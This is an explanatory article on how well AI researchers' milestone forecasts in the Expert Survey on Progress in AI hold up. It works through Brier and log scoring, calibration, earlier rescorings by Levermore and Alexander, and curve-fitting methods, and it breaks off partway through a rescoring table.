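# Scoring AI researchers' milestone forecasts: how well calibrated were they?

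## What did the researchers forecast, and what does scoring a forecast mean?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks people who publish AI research when they expect AI to be able to do particular things, such as fold laundry, win a poker tournament or write a history essay. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that studies the future of AI, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents answer in probabilities and years, so their answers are forecasts that anyone can later compare with events. The first survey ran in May and June 2016, so its ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026.

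The survey is best known for a forecast that could not be checked for a long time. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 45 years, as Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The forecasts for 32 narrower tasks are more useful for judging accuracy, because respondents expected 20 of those tasks to be achieved within a decade. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the survey team's paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that respondents disagree widely with one another and that small changes of wording change the answers a lot. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues take both as signs that the experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions. Both signs come from the answers alone, whereas scoring a forecast requires comparing it with what happened.

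### Who answered

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two of the main machine learning conferences in 2015, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 responded. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at the same two conferences. In 2023 it added four venues and contacted around 20,000 people.

| Survey | Dates | Venues | Responses | Response rate |
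|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May 3 to June 28 | NIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | June 12 to August 3 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 5 to 24 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 15% |

Katja Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods after the 2023 results had appeared in a journal. The *FAQ* still lists the 2024 results as "coming soon".

With response rates like these, people with unusual views may have been more likely to answer. The surveyors kept the invitation vague to limit this bias, and in 2016 they compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not responded. They judged the differences small, although respondents were somewhat more junior, with an average of 8.6 years in the field against 11.1, and about 2,700 citations against 4,500. Such a bias would matter less for scoring forecasts than for an opinion poll, because a forecast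 can be scored regardless of who made it. However, the conclusion applies only to the researchers who chose to answer.

In late 2019, between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put similar questions to researchers with papers at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) bases its forecasts on 296 of the 524 responses. The team also recontacted the 2016 respondents and could match 49 of them across the two surveys.

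### What they forecast

The 2016 survey had 32 narrow tasks, or *milestones*. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of each. Two examples are "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" and "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee." The history essay must be one that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". The theorem milestone requires a system that can "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals", and that also comes up with the theorems. The combined forecasts reached a 50% probability after 3.6 years for poker, 5.6 for laundry, 9.6 for the essay and 43.4 for the theorems.

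For every milestone, the survey asked when the task would be *feasible*, meaning that at least one of the "best resourced labs" could get a system doing it in less than a year if the lab chose to. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to. The forecasts are therefore about what a leading lab could do, which nobody observes directly. A working demonstration shows that a task is feasible, and even suggests that it became feasible some time earlier, since the system took time to build. The lack of a demonstration is much weaker evidence that a task isn't feasible, because labs may not have tried it. For example, one milestone is beating the best human players at new levels of the puzzle game Angry Birds, and it is quite possible that no well-funded lab will ever be interested in doing that.

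Each respondent got the question in one of two forms. In the *fixed-probabilities framing*, respondents estimated how many years it would be until a milestone, such as laundry folding, had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The median answers for laundry folding were 2, 5.5 and 10 years. In the *fixed-years framing*, respondents estimated how likely the milestone was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the median answers for laundry folding were 55%, 95% and 99%.

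Logically these are the same question. Both ask for three points on one curve, the curve that shows how the probability builds up over time. Yet at the ten-year mark the answers in the first form come to 90% and the answers in the second to 55%, and any score for the laundry forecast depends on what one does about that gap. (There is a small trap for anyone rescoring the survey, too. The 2017 paper gives the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50, where AI Impacts' record of the milestone questions has 10, 20 and 50.)

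Each respondent saw a random four of the 32 milestones. At least 24 people answered for each milestone in 2016, and around 250 did in 2023, when the list had grown to 39. In 2017 Grace and colleagues hoped that the near-term milestones would provide evidence about the reliability of individual experts, but four questions are too few to provide much. Suppose someone gives 90% to each of four milestones and all four come true. If the real chance of each was only 60%, and they were independent, all four would still come true 13% of the time. Respondents also saw different sets of milestones, some perhaps harder than others, which makes their individual scores difficult to compare. The sensible thing to score is the *aggregate forecast*, which combines all the answers about a milestone into a single forecast, so the score applies to the group.

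### The Brier score and the log score

To score a forecast, one picks a date, decides whether AI had reached the milestone by then, and writes 1 if it had and 0 if it had not. The number of years between the survey and that date is the *horizon*. Two formulas do most of the work from there. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

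Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to milestone i, and yᵢ is the outcome, 1 or 0. The *log score* uses logarithms:

Log score = −(1/n) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

This looks worse than it is. Because yᵢ is either 1 or 0, only one of the two terms survives for each milestone, and what remains is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For both scores lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Three invented forecasts show the arithmetic:

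| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Mean | | | 0.31 | 0.96 |

A *baseline* is a simple forecast that takes no expertise, and about the crudest one is to say 50% every time. That would have scored 0.25 and 0.69. This forecaster did worse, entirely because of milestone C.

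Conventions for the Brier score differ and are worth checking before comparing published numbers. Some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, and some flip the sign so that higher is better. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) does both, so the coin's score of 0.25 becomes −0.5.

The two scores penalize confident misses differently. If the forecaster had given milestone C 1% instead of 10%, the Brier penalty would rise from 0.81 to 0.98, and it can never exceed 1. The log penalty would double, from 2.30 to 4.61. It would be 6.91 at 0.1% and infinite at 0%, so one event that the forecaster had called impossible outweighs any number of good forecasts. In the survey's fixed-years framing, the median chance given to an AI-written *New York Times* best-seller within ten years was 1%, so at least half of the people who got that question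 said 1% or less. Averaging over many respondents usually pulls the group's figure away from zero, which helps the aggregate forecast avoid the largest log penalties.

Both scores are widely used. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). With only 32 milestones, one or two of them can largely determine the log score, which is a good reason to look at both scores.

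### Why honesty pays

The Brier and log scores, unlike many other plausible scores, are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes scoring as a game against Nature, in which a player quotes a probability, Nature reveals the outcome, and the player receives a penalty that depends on both.

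Suppose the player thinks a milestone has a 70% chance. If she quotes p, her expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p². This comes to 0.21 if she says 70%. It comes to 0.25 if she says 90%, and also if she says 50%. For a true belief q the expected penalty works out as

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is uncertainty that she can do nothing about. The second is the added penalty for reporting a probability other than the one she believes, and it is zero only when p = q. Under the log score, she also does best by reporting what she believes, though the penalties differ. Her expected penalty is 0.61 if she says 70%, 0.69 if she says 50% and 0.76 if she says 90%.

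The plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, lacks this property. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the score rewards exaggeration. The zero–one score counts a forecast as right if it was above 50% and the event happened, or below 50% and the event did not. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this score as proper but not *strictly* proper. No forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, but 51% and 99% always score the same. Checking only whether AI beat or missed the survey's 50% year has much the same weakness, and ignores most of what the respondents said.

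AI Impacts paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so a proper scoring rule gave respondents no incentive to report their true beliefs. Properness still matters when someone compares the researchers with a baseline, because an improper score could rank an exaggerated forecast above a more moderate one that was closer to the true odds.

Under both scores, the average of several people's probabilities never scores worse than those people do on average. If two respondents say 20% and 80% and the milestone happens, their Brier penalties are 0.64 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.34, while their average forecast of 50% gets a penalty of 0.25. A survey's aggregate forecast can therefore score respectably even if the typical respondent forecasts quite poorly.

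### Calibration and discrimination

A single score also combines two skills, and a forecaster can have either without the other. *Calibration* means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. *Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to the milestones that AI goes on to reach than to the others.

If AI reached five of ten milestones by the deadline, a forecaster who had given each one a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts would not help anyone tell which five would happen. A second forecaster who had given 30% to the five that happened and 10% to the five that did not would have perfect discrimination, because she ranked every milestone AI reached above every one it missed. Her calibration would be very poor, because everything she gave 30% happened. Both forecasters would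 have a Brier score of exactly 0.25.

The second forecaster's failing is less serious, because anyone who learned that she was always too cautious could raise her higher figures and have an excellent forecast. No adjustment could make the other forecaster's identical numbers informative. Similarly, if the surveyed researchers had the order of the milestones right but the pace wrong, their forecasts would still be useful after a correction. Forecasts with the right average pace but the wrong order would help someone who wants to know how fast the field is moving, but would be of little help to someone planning around a particular task.

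### What makes this survey hard to score

The formulas need one probability and one outcome per milestone, and the survey supplies neither directly. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows three answer boxes under each task. A respondent who wrote 2, 5.5 and 10 years for laundry gave no probability for year seven. To estimate one, an analyst has to draw a curve through the three points and then combine the curves of many respondents. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that these two steps involve a number of judgement calls.

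Some milestones also have no date yet. If AI has not reached a milestone by the day of scoring, we know only that its date will be later, which statisticians call *censoring*. Scores for forecasts of a quantity such as a date, usually the continuous ranked probability score, require the actual value, which is still unknown for these milestones.

Scoring a forecast also requires judging whether the milestone was met. One milestone requires telephone banking as good as a human operator's "without annoying customers more than humans", and two fair-minded people could disagree about whether a system meets that standard. If the forecast was 90%, changing the outcome from 1 (met) to 0 (not met) raises that milestone's Brier penalty from 0.01 to 0.81, which raises the mean over 32 milestones by 0.025. Deadlines can make scores unfair even when everyone agrees on the facts. Zhang and colleagues give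 the example of an event that arrives a week late, so that a nearly right forecast gets a relatively bad score.

Finally, the milestones are few and related. If all 32 were independent and each had a 50% chance, between 11 and 21 of them would happen about 19 times in 20, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could appear to be far off by luck. The milestones are also far from independent. Three concern translation, three concern answering questions, and another is the history essay. A single advance in language modelling could achieve most of these at once, and a forecaster who failed to predict it would be wrong about half a dozen milestones.

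## What did the first attempts at scoring find?

In 2023 two writers checked the 2016 forecasts against events, and both found that the researchers had done fairly well. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared the forecast dates with when AI reached the milestones. He then did the same for the 2022 survey, and those forecasts did so badly that he began to doubt the first result.

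### How Levermore scored the forecasts

Patrick Levermore published his score in March 2023 as a blog post for Rethink Priorities, a research organization. He started with the median number of years that respondents to the fixed-probabilities form gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone. He left out respondents who got the fixed-years form, because its shortest period was ten years and only about six and a half had passed. In a sample of ten milestones where he could compare the two forms at ten years, the fixed-years answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. His score therefore covers only half the respondents, and the other half might have scored differently.

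Levermore read the forecasts at 5.5 years after the survey and checked whether anyone had publicly done each task by February 2023, which he counted as 6.5 years after the survey. He left a year between the two because the definition of "feasible" allows up to a year for building a system, so a lab that began work on a feasible task at 5.5 years should have finished by 6.5. The extra year helps the researchers slightly. If he had read the forecasts at 6.5 years and kept the same outcomes, the score would have been 0.23. The whole difference comes from Angry Birds, which respondents had given a 90% chance within six years.

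The respondents gave no probability for 5.5 years exactly, so Levermore rounded down to the last one they had passed. Python code had a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten, so he scored it as a 10% forecast. Four milestones had not yet reached even their 10% year, and he rounded those up to 10%. Every forecast therefore became 10%, 50% or 90%. This is the complete set, with Levermore's judgement of each outcome:

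| Milestone | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Probability used | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 90% | Yes |
| Group images of unseen objects | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 50% | Yes |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50% | Yes |
| Answer factoid questions | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50% | Yes |
| Beat the best at StarCraft 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50% | No |
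| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 50% | No |
| Beat Atari novices after 20 minutes' training | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50% | No |
| Fold laundry | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 50% | No |
| Video of a scene from a new angle | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10% | Yes |
| Transcribe speech | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10% | Yes |
| Write simple Python code | 3 | 10 | 20 | 10% | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | Yes |
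| Answer questions with no settled answer | 4 | 10 | 17.5 | 10% | Yes |
| Explain a machine's game moves | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | Yes |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 3 | 7 | 15 | 10% | No |
| Telephone banking | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10% | No |
| Recognize an object seen once | 4.5 | 8 | 20 | 10% | No |
| Win at Go with human-scale practice | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 10% | No |
| High-school history essay | 2 | 7 | 15 | 10% | No |
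| Translate speech using subtitled films | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | No |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | No |
| Play a random computer game | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | No |
| Beat professionals at all Atari games | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10% | No |
| Win a 5 km race on two legs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10% | No |
| Top 40 song | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10% | No |
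| Imitate a Taylor Swift song | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10% | No |
| Find the laws of a virtual world | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10% | No |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 10 | 20 | 50 | 10% | No |
| Publishable theorems | 10 | 50 | 90 | 10% | No |
| *New York Times* best-seller | 10 | 30 | 50 | 10% | No |
| Putnam mathematics competition | 15 | 35 | 55 | 10% | No |

Every forecast was 10%, 50% or 90%, so anyone can check the score by hand. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if AI met the milestone and 0.01 if it did not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, and the only 90% forecast, for poker, scored 0.01.

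| Probability used | Milestones | Met | Share met | Total Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 31% | 6.80 |

Dividing the total penalty of 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125, which matches Levermore's 0.21. (Levermore first published 0.19, then revised it after changing his mind about two outcomes.) The revised score is slightly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Six milestones account for 71% of the total penalty. AI met all six, but respondents had given each a 10% chance, on Levermore's rounding. About a quarter of the total comes from the 50% forecasts, which receive the same penalty whether or not the milestone is met.

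### What the score says about calibration

The fourth column of that table is a small calibration check. AI met six of the 24 milestones in the 10% group, or 25%. If those milestones were independent and each really had a 10% chance, six or more successes would happen only about 3% of the time. However, much of the gap comes from rounding, so it overstates how cautious the forecasts were. Anyone who gave Python a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten must have thought the chance was above 10% at 5.5 years. A straight line between the two points gives 24%.

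Levermore knew this, and to estimate how many milestones the respondents had expected to be met, he used finer probabilities that he judged by eye. He put four milestones at 5%, fourteen at 15%, six at 30%, five at 55%, two at 80% and one at 90%. These add up to 9.35, the basis for his headline comparison of about 9 milestones expected and 10 met. The rounded probabilities behind the Brier score add up to only 6.8. His two headline results therefore use different probabilities for the same answers, and only the comparison of totals looks like good calibration.

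Even that comparison is less impressive when the milestones are grouped by forecast probability. On the finer estimates, about 4.1 of the 24 milestones in the lowest group should have been met, and six were. In the middle group, about 4.4 of the seven should have been met, and three were. The forecasts were too low for milestones that respondents thought unlikely and too high for those they gave roughly even odds, and the two errors nearly cancel in the total. With so few milestones, differences of one or two could easily be due to chance. The total is uncertain too, since Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones met ran from 7 to 15.

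The errors have a pattern. In the middle group, AI had not met four milestones: StarCraft, Angry Birds, fast learning of Atari games, and laundry. The six it had met in the lowest group involve language, code or video. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. If so, these ten errors may reflect only two surprises, fast progress in language models and slow progress in robotics. Games may also have lagged because few well-funded labs were trying to win them by 2023.

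One of Levermore's caveats was that he counted only public achievements, so labs may have been capable of more than he credited them with. He saw this as a reason to think his count of ten was conservative, but counting more milestones as met could not improve the researchers' score. All the milestones he judged unmet had forecasts of 10% or 50%. Counting a 50% milestone as met would not change the score, and counting a 10% milestone as met would worsen the mean score by 0.025.

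Levermore thought that the rounding, by contrast, unfairly penalized the researchers. He estimated that the shortcuts in his method raised the Brier score by 5–10% overall, or 0.01 to 0.02. He also warned that accuracy over six years may be a poor guide to accuracy over forty. He advised anyone sceptical of the experts' timelines to move slightly towards them, which seems about right given a score of 0.21 on 32 related questions.

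### Alexander's check of the 2016 dates

Alexander, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, used a simpler test. For each milestone, he took the year by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance of success and compared it with the year AI reached it. He reasoned that unbiased medians should be too early about as often as too late. He counted six of each and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". The history essay forecast impressed him most. Its median date was 2023, and he judged that AI met the milestone that year. Levermore, who looked only at systems available by February, counted it as unmet.

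The years in Alexander's table do not quite match his count. Six milestones came before their median date, the same six that make up most of Levermore's Brier penalty, but eight seem to have missed theirs. Telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari test and laundry were still unmet after their median dates. Image grouping, list sorting and factoid questions arrived between half a year and a year late. Those three delays are within the year that the definition of "feasible" allows for building a system, and counting them as on time leaves five milestones late and six early. Either way, the forecasts show no clear bias towards optimism or pessimism, so his conclusion still holds.

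Alexander also reported that the respondents had been badly wrong only once, when they gave Angry Birds a 90% chance by 2022. But only three of the 32 milestones had a 90% date that had already passed (poker, Angry Birds and image grouping), and one miss in three is too little evidence to judge the forecasts by. Levermore's table has no such miss, because at 5.5 years the Angry Birds forecast still counted as 50%. The history essay forecast, which matched the exact year, also needed some luck, since the median respondent's 10% and 90% years were as far apart as 2018 and 2031.

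### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the first survey with almost identical questions. It closed a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Alexander, only about 6% of the respondents had taken part in 2016.

By his count, nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents had forecast, and none came on time or later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Three had already happened when the survey went out. A poker program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, and Alexander's judges dated image grouping and simple Python code to 2021. ChatGPT achieved five more, and the last was the history essay.

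| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Met, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unseen images | 2020.5 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Sort long lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Factoid questions | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
| Open-ended questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
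| Explain game moves | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| History essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

On these nine milestones, the dates forecast in 2016 were off by an average of 2.2 years, and those forecast in 2022 by 5.7 years. The later group had six more years of evidence but did worse on every milestone except Python.

Some of this contrast comes from how Alexander made the comparison. In a table of milestones that AI has already met, forecasts can only be wrong by being late or slightly early, so the comparison favours whichever group named earlier dates. The score of nine to nothing was also bound to be one-sided, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no forecast could have proved too early by 2023. The count of nine could also have been eleven, because Alexander's table for 2016 lists video from a new angle and speech transcription as met, while his table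 for 2022 lists them as unmet.

The most important finding is that eight of the 32 milestones arrived when the forecasts had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. Even if all 32 had been given exactly 10%, a well-calibrated group would expect only about three to arrive that early. Alexander also found that respondents were poor at predicting which milestones would come first. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method, and Angry Birds, the milestone they expected first, was still unmet.

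### Did respondents just give the same number of years?

Alexander's explanation draws on Platt's Law, named after Charles Platt, who noticed that forecasts of transformative AI tend to fall about 30 years after the date they are made. Alexander suggests that respondents in both 2016 and 2022 did something similar for individual tasks. In his view, most had never thought hard about when AI would win at poker or write songs, so they picked a number of years that sounded reasonable: a few for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for middling ones, and about fifty for hard ones. Those guesses happened to fit what came next in 2016 but were far too long in 2022.

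If respondents always gave the same number of years, the good result of 2016 would be largely a coincidence, and every date should have moved six years later between the two surveys. If they had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new, no date should have moved. Alexander found a median shift of three years, halfway between. The mean shift was only about one year, because three hard milestones moved much earlier: theorems by 29 years, the Putnam competition by 24 and the best-seller by 14.

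The median of three years describes very few of the milestones, though. Fifteen dates moved between four and eight years later, and nine moved by a year or less in either direction. They separate fairly well by whether the 2016 date had already passed when the second survey took place:

| Median date in the 2016 survey | Milestones | Median shift by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 9 | 5.5 years later |
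| After 2022 | 23 | 1 year later |

For the nine milestones in the first row, some delay was unavoidable, because anyone who thinks in mid-2022 that a task is still undone cannot keep predicting 2021. Giving the same number of years again can even be rational. If a milestone has a 13% chance of happening in each year, regardless of what happened before, the median wait is five years. After six years in which nothing has happened, the median remaining wait is still five years. So the shift for laundry, from 2021.5 to 2027, is not evidence of thoughtless answering. The same shift for poker is evidence of it, unless the respondents had some reason to think that nobody had done it.

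The strict version of Alexander's explanation fails for the other 23 milestones, whose predicted dates barely moved. Across all 32 milestones, the median number of years until the milestone fell for 25, stayed the same for five and grew for two. The hard tasks did not stay at about fifty years either, as the forecast fell from 50 years to 15 for theorems and from 35 to five for the Putnam competition.

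Later data also count against the idea that forecasts stay a constant number of years away. Grace and colleagues found that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones, and by an average of one year across all 32. If the distance had stayed constant, the dates would have moved more than a year later. In their preprint, they also used the fixed-probabilities answers alone to test whether the number of years to a 50% chance had changed. It fell for 27 of the 32 milestones, and the drop was statistically significant at the 5% level for seven of them, where chance alone would produce one or two. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so respondents do seem to react to progress once they can see it.

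A looser version of the explanation holds up better. Perhaps respondents do fall back on a default number of years, and that default halved between 2016 and 2022 as the field grew more confident. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years, and in 2022, 16 of them were exactly five. People tend to give round numbers like these when they have no particular view, and it would be odd if half of such a varied list of tasks really had the same median date. Defaults would also help to explain the weak correlation, since forecasts that give half the milestones the same date contain little information about their order. But the medians alone can't confirm this, because a shift from ten years to five, six years later, is also roughly what someone with a stable date in mind would produce.

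The gap between answers to the two forms of the question also supports Alexander's suspicion that people made up their responses on the spot. For image grouping in 2016, the 50% date was about 2020 in one form and 2026 in the other.

### Or did they think the questions meant something harder?

The 2022 results may understate the researchers' accuracy. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 survey, including any they thought AI had already done. A researcher who saw such a task on a survey about the future might assume the question meant something more difficult. She would then be forecasting a different milestone, and it would be unfair to score her answer against the easier one.

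The questionnaire that AI Impacts used in 2022 gave her some reason to think so. It asked how many years it would be until each task was feasible, but gave no instruction for tasks that already were. Several tasks came with notes on the state of the art that dated from 2015 and 2016. One note read "currently, deep networks often need hundreds of examples" to learn a new class of object. Some tasks also had strict conditions that are easily forgotten when judging outcomes. In the Python milestone, the system gets only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. A language model trained on published code that includes many sorting programs arguably does not meet that condition. The list-sorting milestone similarly requires a system to *learn* to sort "without being given the form of the solution".

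The poker milestone had no such conditions, but its median forecast rose from three years in 2016 to five in 2022, after a machine called Pluribus had beaten professionals. A tendency to place milestones a constant number of years away can't explain that rise. Some respondents may have assumed the question meant something harder, or may have worked in other areas and never heard of Pluribus. The rise could also be noise, because some milestones in 2016 had as few as 24 answers split between two forms of the question, so the earlier median may rest on about a dozen people.

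Alexander considered this reading and treated the five milestones he credits to ChatGPT as a control group. They were still unmet when the survey closed, so nobody had reason to suspect a trick. The right answer was a few months, but the respondents' medians were between four and ten years, no better than for the milestones that AI had already met. He also notes that a few respondents answered zero for tasks already achieved, so the form allowed it.

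This is good evidence that misreading the questions is not the main problem, but the control is weaker than he suggests. OpenAI released ChatGPT within four months, so by the survey's definition those five tasks were already feasible in the summer of 2022 and the correct answer was zero. Respondents outside OpenAI had no direct way of knowing that. The five misses are also hardly independent, because one system met all five milestones. A group that underestimated language models in 2022 but was otherwise sensible would have missed every one.

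The possibility that respondents had harder tasks in mind can therefore explain at most the three milestones that AI had met before the survey, and it is most convincing for Python. Most of the bad result comes from respondents not realizing how capable language models already were. The 2016 respondents also gave too late a date, 2026, for three of the five ChatGPT milestones, but they had made their forecasts six years earlier. An "already feasible" box beside each task would have shown how many of the 2022 respondents didn't know what AI could do and how many had a stricter test in mind.

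## How do three answers become a probability that can be scored?

Levermore needed a probability for 5.5 years after the survey, but no respondent had given one, so he rounded. The survey team instead draws a smooth curve for each respondent and averages the curves. Switching between methods like these can change the forecast for a single milestone by nearly 30 percentage points, but it changes the overall Brier score much less.

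### Fitting a curve to each respondent's answers

Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution for the 2016 answers, which is a standard model of waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. When k is a whole number, the curve describes how long it takes to get through k steps in a row if each step takes θ years on average. The chance of success within t years is

F(t; k, θ) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

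where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year t and a probability p. The fitting works the same way for both forms of the question. A computer searches for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

This is the method of least squares. It has the same form as the Brier score, but it compares the curve with the respondent's answers rather than with what happened.

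A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, the shape k and the scale θ, so it can match three answers exactly only by luck. Changing θ stretches the whole curve, so the ratios between the years depend on k alone. For the history essay, the median answers were 2 years for a 10% chance, 7 for 50% and 15 for 90%. A gamma curve that passes through the first two points reaches 90% after about 17 years. The least-squares fit has a k of about 2.05 and a θ of about four years. It gives 8%, 51% and 89% where the answers were 10%, 50% and 90%, which is a decent fit.

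Once every respondent has a curve, the team averages the curves at each year to get the aggregate forecast. The headline figure for the milestone is the year in which this forecast crosses 50%. Grace and colleagues did the same in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 they first left out about 1,350 of 17,793 responses, mostly because the answers were incomplete or contained probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. They recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years.

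### Curves that ignore an answer

Adamczewski later examined the individual fits to the 2023 answers. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In those, the curve matched two of the three answers but was far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

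Squared error allows this because it hardly penalizes mistakes near the ends of the scale. A curve that is too high at the 90% answer can't be off by more than ten points, which costs at most 0.01. A miss at the 50% answer can cost up to 0.25. Yet 90% means odds of 9 to 1, while the fitted probability means odds of several thousand to one. If the event then failed to happen within the 150 years, the respondent's log penalty would be about 8.5 instead of 2.3, for a forecast that he or she never made. (Respondents never saw the curves.)

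Adamczewski recommends fitting with the log loss instead:

−Σ [pⱼ ln F(tⱼ) + (1 − pⱼ) ln(1 − F(tⱼ))]

This is the log score with the respondent's stated probability in place of the outcome. Under squared error, fitting 99.98% to an answer of 90% is no worse than fitting 60% to an answer of 50%. But the first error raises the log loss above its minimum by more than 25 times as much as the second. In his plots, the curves fitted this way now reflect the 10% and 90% answers, though a gamma curve still can't match all three answers. To match them all, he uses interpolation, which draws a smooth curve through every point. His interpolation method is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves.

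Adamczewski tried several families of curve with both criteria, and the aggregate forecast barely changed. He found this a little surprising, and suggests that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones. That should hold for the large 2023 sample, but it is less certain for 2016, when no milestone had more than 52 answers and a few bad fits could have more influence.

### One milestone at 5.5 years

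The history essay shows how much can depend on filling the gap between two answers. Levermore's date falls between the 10% answer at two years and the 50% answer at seven. He rounded down to 10%. A straight line between the two points gives

10% + 40% × (5.5 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 38%

and the gamma curve fitted to the three medians gives 39%.

| Method | Forecast at 5.5 years | Brier penalty if met | Brier penalty if not met |
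|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding down | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Straight line | 38% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Gamma curve | 39% | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The straight line and the gamma curve give nearly the same probability, just under 40%, while rounding gives 10%. Levermore judged the essay milestone unmet in February 2023, so rounding improved the researchers' score here.

### Rescoring all 32 milestones

Levermore believed that rounding had unfairly penalized the researchers, and that his shortcuts together had raised their Brier score by 5–10%. If so, a finer method should lower the score from 0.21 to about 0.20. Drawing straight lines between the published medians is enough to check this, using the same outcomes as Levermore. For the four milestones whose 10% year had not yet arrived, the line can start from 0% on the date of the survey.

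| Forecast at 5.5 years | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Poker | |
| 80% | | Angry Birds |
| 70% | Grouping images | |
| 54% | Sorting lists, factoid questions | StarCraft, Atari after 20 minutes |
| 50% | | Laundry |
| 43% | | Telephone banking |
| 38% | | History essay |
| 35% | | Translation |
| 26% | | Go with human-scale practice |
| 24% | Python code | |
| 21% | | Object seen once |
| 20% | Questions with no settled answer | |
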